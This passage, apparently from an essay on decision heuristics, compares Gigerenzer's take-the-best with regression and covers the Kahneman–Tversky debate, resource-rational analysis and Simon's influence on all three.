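| Football team in the top division | 87% | 30% |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | 38% |
| State capital | 77% | 30% |
| One-letter licence plate code | 75% | 34% |
| University | 71% | 51% |
| In the industrial belt | 56% | 30% |
| Formerly in East Germany | 51% | 27% |

Suppose someone is judging whether Munich or Heidelberg has the larger population. They recognise both cities, know that neither is the national capital, and don't know whether either is an exposition site. They do know that Munich has a top football team and Heidelberg doesn't, so they choose Munich and stop there, which means that no cue further down the list can change their answer.

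### The contests against regression

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and who knew different amounts about them. They answered the question for all 3,403 pairs of cities. The main alternative to take-the-best was multiple regression, a statistical method that finds the cue weights that best fit known data.

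Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8 per cent of the time and regression 65.7 per cent. Take-the-best used an average of 5.9 of the 20 possible pieces of information per question. When people knew every fact about the cities they recognised, regression was slightly more accurate, at 69.4 per cent compared with 69.1 per cent.

This contest tested how well the methods fit known data rather than how well they predicted new data. Regression was tested on the same 83 cities whose populations were used to set its weights, and take-the-best used cue validities from those cities too.

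Much of the success also came from recognition. In a pilot study, when Chicago students recognised only one of two cities, it was the larger one about 80 per cent of the time, and the simulation used this figure. Two other methods that weighed positive and negative facts scored only 62 per cent, because they sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein added the rule of choosing the recognised city, these methods did as well as the others.

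People who rely on recognition can even do better by knowing less. A person who recognises half of the cities, and knows nothing else about them, can use recognition for about half of the pairs. They get 80 per cent of those right and guess the rest, for a total of 65 per cent. Someone who recognises all 83 cities but knows nothing else about them has to guess every time and scores 50 per cent.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a better test in 1999, using 20 sets of real data on subjects such as dropout rates in Chicago high schools. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages:

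| Method | Cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| One cue at a time, in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Counting cues for and against | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fit the known data best, but its accuracy fell nine points on new data, while take-the-best's fell four. Using a single cue isn't enough to beat regression, since people who looked up cues in random order would do worse.

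Stronger competing methods didn't reverse the result for the German cities. Nick Chater and colleagues (2003) found that a neural network and other complex methods overtook take-the-best once they had learned from more than about 40 per cent of the cities. But the test included the cities the methods had learned from. When Brighton tested them only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size.

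### How ignoring information can reduce error

Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

In this formula, bias is how far a method's average prediction, taken over many samples of data, is from the truth. This is narrower than Tversky and Kahneman's use of the word. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is the part that nobody can predict.

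Suppose a crude method of forecasting temperatures is always 2 degrees too low. Its squared bias is 4 and its variance is zero. A more flexible method is right on average, but its forecast is 3 degrees too high or 3 degrees too low, depending on which days it learned from. Its bias is zero and its variance is 9, so the crude method has the lower mean squared error. With much more data, the flexible method's errors might shrink to 1 degree, and its mean squared error would then be 1, lower than the crude method's 4.

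Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting curves to random samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures in 2000. The more flexible the curve, the better it fitted those 30 days, but beyond a certain point it predicted the other days less well, because it followed chance warm and cold spells. Regression has the same problem when it estimates many weights from few examples. A person using take-the-best has to learn only the order of the cues and which way each one points.

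Take-the-best therefore tends to do well when examples are few and the data are noisy. It also does well when cues overlap, so that later ones add little, and when importance falls steeply from one cue to the next. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, give the weights 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16 as an example. The last four add up to 15/16, so they can't outweigh the first, and someone who weighs all five cues will make the same choices as someone using take-the-best. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the second and third cues together can outweigh the first, so stopping early can lead to the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that regression eventually becomes more accurate as data accumulate.

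Even so, it is hard to predict where take-the-best will work. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which the cues were unrelated to each other and each was much less important than the one before. Take-the-best had no statistical bias in this environment, but its higher variance made it less accurate than a version that adjusts each cue's validity for the cues before it.

Complex methods of investing may need a lot of data to beat a simple rule. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared 14 methods of choosing a portfolio with simply dividing the money equally. They gave each method ten years of data, and none consistently did better than equal shares. They estimated that with 25 assets, the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat equal shares.

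Ignoring information may not be the best remedy, however. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018) showed that take-the-best and regression are opposite ends of a range of methods. The methods in between use all of the cues but rely only partly on weights estimated from small samples. Some of these did better than both extremes in every simulation, including those on the 20 data sets from 1999. Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, object that this work covers only a few basic heuristics in simple settings. That limits the result, but the claim that less information is better is based largely on the same heuristics and data. A simple rule can predict better than regression, but the contests don't show that it predicts better than every method that uses more information.

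### The exchange of 1996

In 1996 *Psychological Review* published Kahneman and Tversky's answer to several years of criticism, together with a reply by Gigerenzer. Much of the exchange was about the Linda problem and whether asking about frequencies removes the error, but the two sides also disagreed about which norms apply and what counts as an explanation.

Kahneman and Tversky called Gigerenzer's refusal to apply the rules of probability to single events "normative agnosticism", and thought it far too permissive. If no standard applied to judgments about single events, it wouldn't be a mistake to say that there is a 99 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 99 per cent chance of no rain. They also pointed out that any given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, even if nobody can put a number on either. This second point is a good answer to Gigerenzer because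 it depends only on the fact that dying within a year includes dying within a week, whatever probability means.

Gigerenzer also disagreed with Kahneman and Tversky about overconfidence. People who say they are 90 per cent sure of their answers to quiz questions are often right only about 75 per cent of the time. Gigerenzer blamed the questions, which experimenters tend to choose because they are tricky, and predicted that overconfidence would disappear if the questions were selected at random. The chapter *Cognitive Illusion Controversy* argues more generally that researchers should test people in conditions like those in which they usually think. Kahneman and Tversky replied that overconfidence did disappear in some experiments with random questions, but only when the questions were fairly easy.

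In one study, students were right 72 per cent of the time and were 81 per cent sure of each answer on average, but they estimated that they had got only 63 per cent right. Gigerenzer took such gaps between people's confidence in single answers and their estimates of the total as evidence against Kahneman and Tversky. Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had predicted the gaps, since people judge a single case by its details and neglect how similar cases have turned out. On this point, the two sides mostly disagreed about whether to call the students' confidence a mistake.

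Gigerenzer complained that names such as "representativeness" are too vague. Kahneman and Tversky answered that psychology has many useful principles that don't cover every case, such as the rules describing how people see shapes as groups.

Gigerenzer and Brighton later gave an example that supports the complaint. Psychologists have used representativeness to explain why gamblers expect black after a run of reds, and also why basketball fans expect a player who has scored several times to score again. Because representativeness can explain both expectations, it can't by itself predict which one people will have. Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer suggested in 2004 that people expect a run to end if they think chance produced it, and to continue if they think skill did. This prediction can be tested, but it depends on people's beliefs about causes, not only on resemblance.

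### Can a good fit excuse an incoherent choice?

The usual argument against incoherent preferences is that someone could exploit them. The tenant whose preferences among three flats went in a circle might pay £1 to swap each flat for one they liked better. After three swaps, the tenant would be back in the first flat and £3 poorer.

Real people seldom go round such a circle twice. Gigerenzer's *Embodied Heuristics* (2021) cites a review he wrote with Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig, which found little or no evidence that people who break such rules are less healthy, wealthy or happy. This fairly challenges the assumption that incoherence is harmful. But Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff (2007) found some evidence that it is. They gave 360 people decision tests, some of which measured consistency. People who did better reported fewer bad outcomes, such as missed flights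 and bankruptcies, even after the researchers allowed for general mental ability. The study can't prove that incoherence caused the bad outcomes, and the tests measured other skills too.

Some choices that look incoherent are sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how an animal's present food options can indicate what will be available soon. The animal may then do best by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, because each pair of options indicates something different about future food.

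This defence doesn't work for dominated choices. Most of the students who decided separately about Tversky and Kahneman's two gambles ended up with a combination that was $10 worse whatever happened. Their choice also fails by Gigerenzer's standard, because it leaves them with less money and isn't just inconsistent. Gigerenzer also cites Savage, who thought it would be "utterly ridiculous" to apply expected utility theory outside "small worlds", where every possible outcome is known. But a choice between gambles with stated prizes and odds is a small world, unlike planning a picnic, so Savage's objection doesn't apply to it.

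A good fit to the environment can justify a habit without justifying every choice it leads to. Deciding one thing at a time saves effort and usually does little harm, so a person may be right to keep doing it even after admitting that it misled them in a particular case.

### Can the cost of thinking explain anything?

The opposite worry about resource-rational analysis is that its standard is too lenient. In the price example, stopping with an error of £4 is best if each adjustment costs between 2p and 4p, and stopping with an error of £8 is best if each costs between 4p and 8p. A researcher who picks the cost after seeing one estimate can therefore make almost any error look efficient.

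Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the cost of each adjustment first and then changing the situation. Suppose each adjustment still costs 3p, but every pound of error now costs 2p instead of 1p. A fourth adjustment would save 4p and a fifth only 2p, so people should make four and end up £2 too low. If they still stop when they are £4 too low, the account is wrong.

Lieder and colleagues' experiments on anchoring used tests of this kind, and people did adjust further when errors carried larger penalties. Other findings are less favourable to the resource-rational view. The planners in Huys's experiment stopped thinking ahead when they came to a large loss, and did so about as often when it cost them money as when it didn't. A defender could reply that the habit is useful in ordinary life, but that claim needs evidence from ordinary life. In 2025, Castanheira and colleagues found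 that people planning a route also noticed irrelevant obstacles close to important ones. A resource-rational analyst could explain this by adding a penalty to the model for attending to scattered objects. The explanation may be right, but it would support the resource-rational view only if it also predicted something new.

Lieder and Griffiths build such revisions into their method. Researchers start by assuming that people make the best use of their resources, compare the predictions with behaviour, and revise their assumptions about which mental procedures people use and how much time and effort these take. They are supposed to stop when the model fits well enough or when people clearly depart from it. This makes resource-rational analysis a useful way to find models but a weaker way to judge whether people are rational, because the researchers assumed at the start that they were.

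Todd and Gigerenzer had earlier made a more basic objection, similar to Conlisk's, that working out when to stop thinking also takes calculation. Lieder and Griffiths avoid this objection by having the researcher do the optimisation. People only have to use a good procedure, which may come from evolution or experience. Lieder and Griffiths then need to explain how evolution or experience produces it.

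### How do people choose a heuristic?

Gigerenzer's group has a similar problem. Nine cues can be ordered in 362,880 ways. Take-the-best avoids searching through these orders by ranking each cue on its own validity, but the simulated people in the 1996 study were given the correct ranking. Calculating it exactly requires knowing the populations of all 83 cities, and anyone who knew those wouldn't need cues. Real people have to estimate the ranking from the examples they have met, so the 1999 contest is more realistic.

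People also have to decide when to use take-the-best and when to use something else. Gigerenzer and Brighton suggest that this depends partly on what a person remembers. Suppose a visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 has to predict whether Andy Roddick or Tommy Robredo will win their match. If the visitor has heard only of Roddick, they can choose the name they know, but they can't compare the two players' records. If they have heard of both, recognition doesn't help. The visitor can rule out these heuristics without calculating anything, though a tennis fan who knows a lot about both players will still have several to choose from.

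Experience can narrow the choice further. People in Rieskamp and Otto's experiment gradually learned which strategy worked. In 2017 Lieder and Griffiths proposed that people learn to predict how well each strategy will work from simple features of the problem, such as its length. This takes far less effort than trying out every strategy, but it requires practice with similar problems. Chen and colleagues' 2026 planner simplifies its map as it goes along, so it doesn't need to make a separate choice.

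It is harder to explain where a good set of heuristics comes from. Maria Otworowska and colleagues (2018) proved that finding a set of heuristics that fits its environment well is, in general, intractable. As the problem grows, the search becomes impossibly long, for evolution as much as for a person. The proof covers the hardest cases, and real environments may be easier. People may also get by with heuristics that are good enough. But anyone who claims that a particular heuristic fits its environment has to show that it does.

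### What each side took from Simon

All three groups build on Simon's work. Tversky and Kahneman shared his view that people can't carry out the calculations economic theory assumes they make, and like him they tested that theory against behaviour. Gigerenzer's group took up his interest in the environment and his preference for step-by-step models. Lieder and Griffiths, like Simon, judge a way of thinking by what limited minds can do.

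Gigerenzer complains that two of these readings distort Simon. He says economists turned bounded rationality into optimisation with extra costs, psychologists turned it into a list of errors, and both kept the old theory as the standard. Simon did reject the economists' version. Todd and Gigerenzer quote him as writing in 1991 that bounded rationality "is not the study of optimization in relation to task environments". This counts against resource-rational analysis as a reading of Simon, but it could still be correct as a theory.

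The dispute continues. Fu and Sridharan repeat Gigerenzer's reading, citing a 2026 work by Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer. They use simple heuristics in an AI assistant that works out which object a person means. The assistant did better than systems based on language models, which is a good reason to build assistants this way but isn't evidence about how people choose.

In *Herbert Simon's Decision-Making Approach* (2010), Campitelli and Gobet argue that the research programmes of Kahneman and Tversky and of Gigerenzer both left out a large part of Simon's work. Simon spent decades studying experts, especially chess players. He thought the quality of a decision depends on the person's expertise, and that researchers should study the thinking itself as well as the final choice. Campitelli and Gobet object that Tversky and Kahneman treated human thinking as fixed, although experts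 can improve their heuristics. They credit Gigerenzer with using realistic tasks, but suspect that simple heuristics seem important only because he didn't compare enough kinds of tasks and people.

Both programmes had studied experts, including doctors, but mostly to see whether they made the same errors or used the same shortcuts as everyone else. Comparing experts directly with beginners is more informative. In 2009 Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mandeep Dhami asked burglars, police officers and students which of two houses was more likely to be burgled. Take-the-best described the burglars' and police officers' answers best, while the students seemed to weigh all the cues. Campitelli and Gobet were therefore right that expertise matters, but in this case the experts used the simpler rule.
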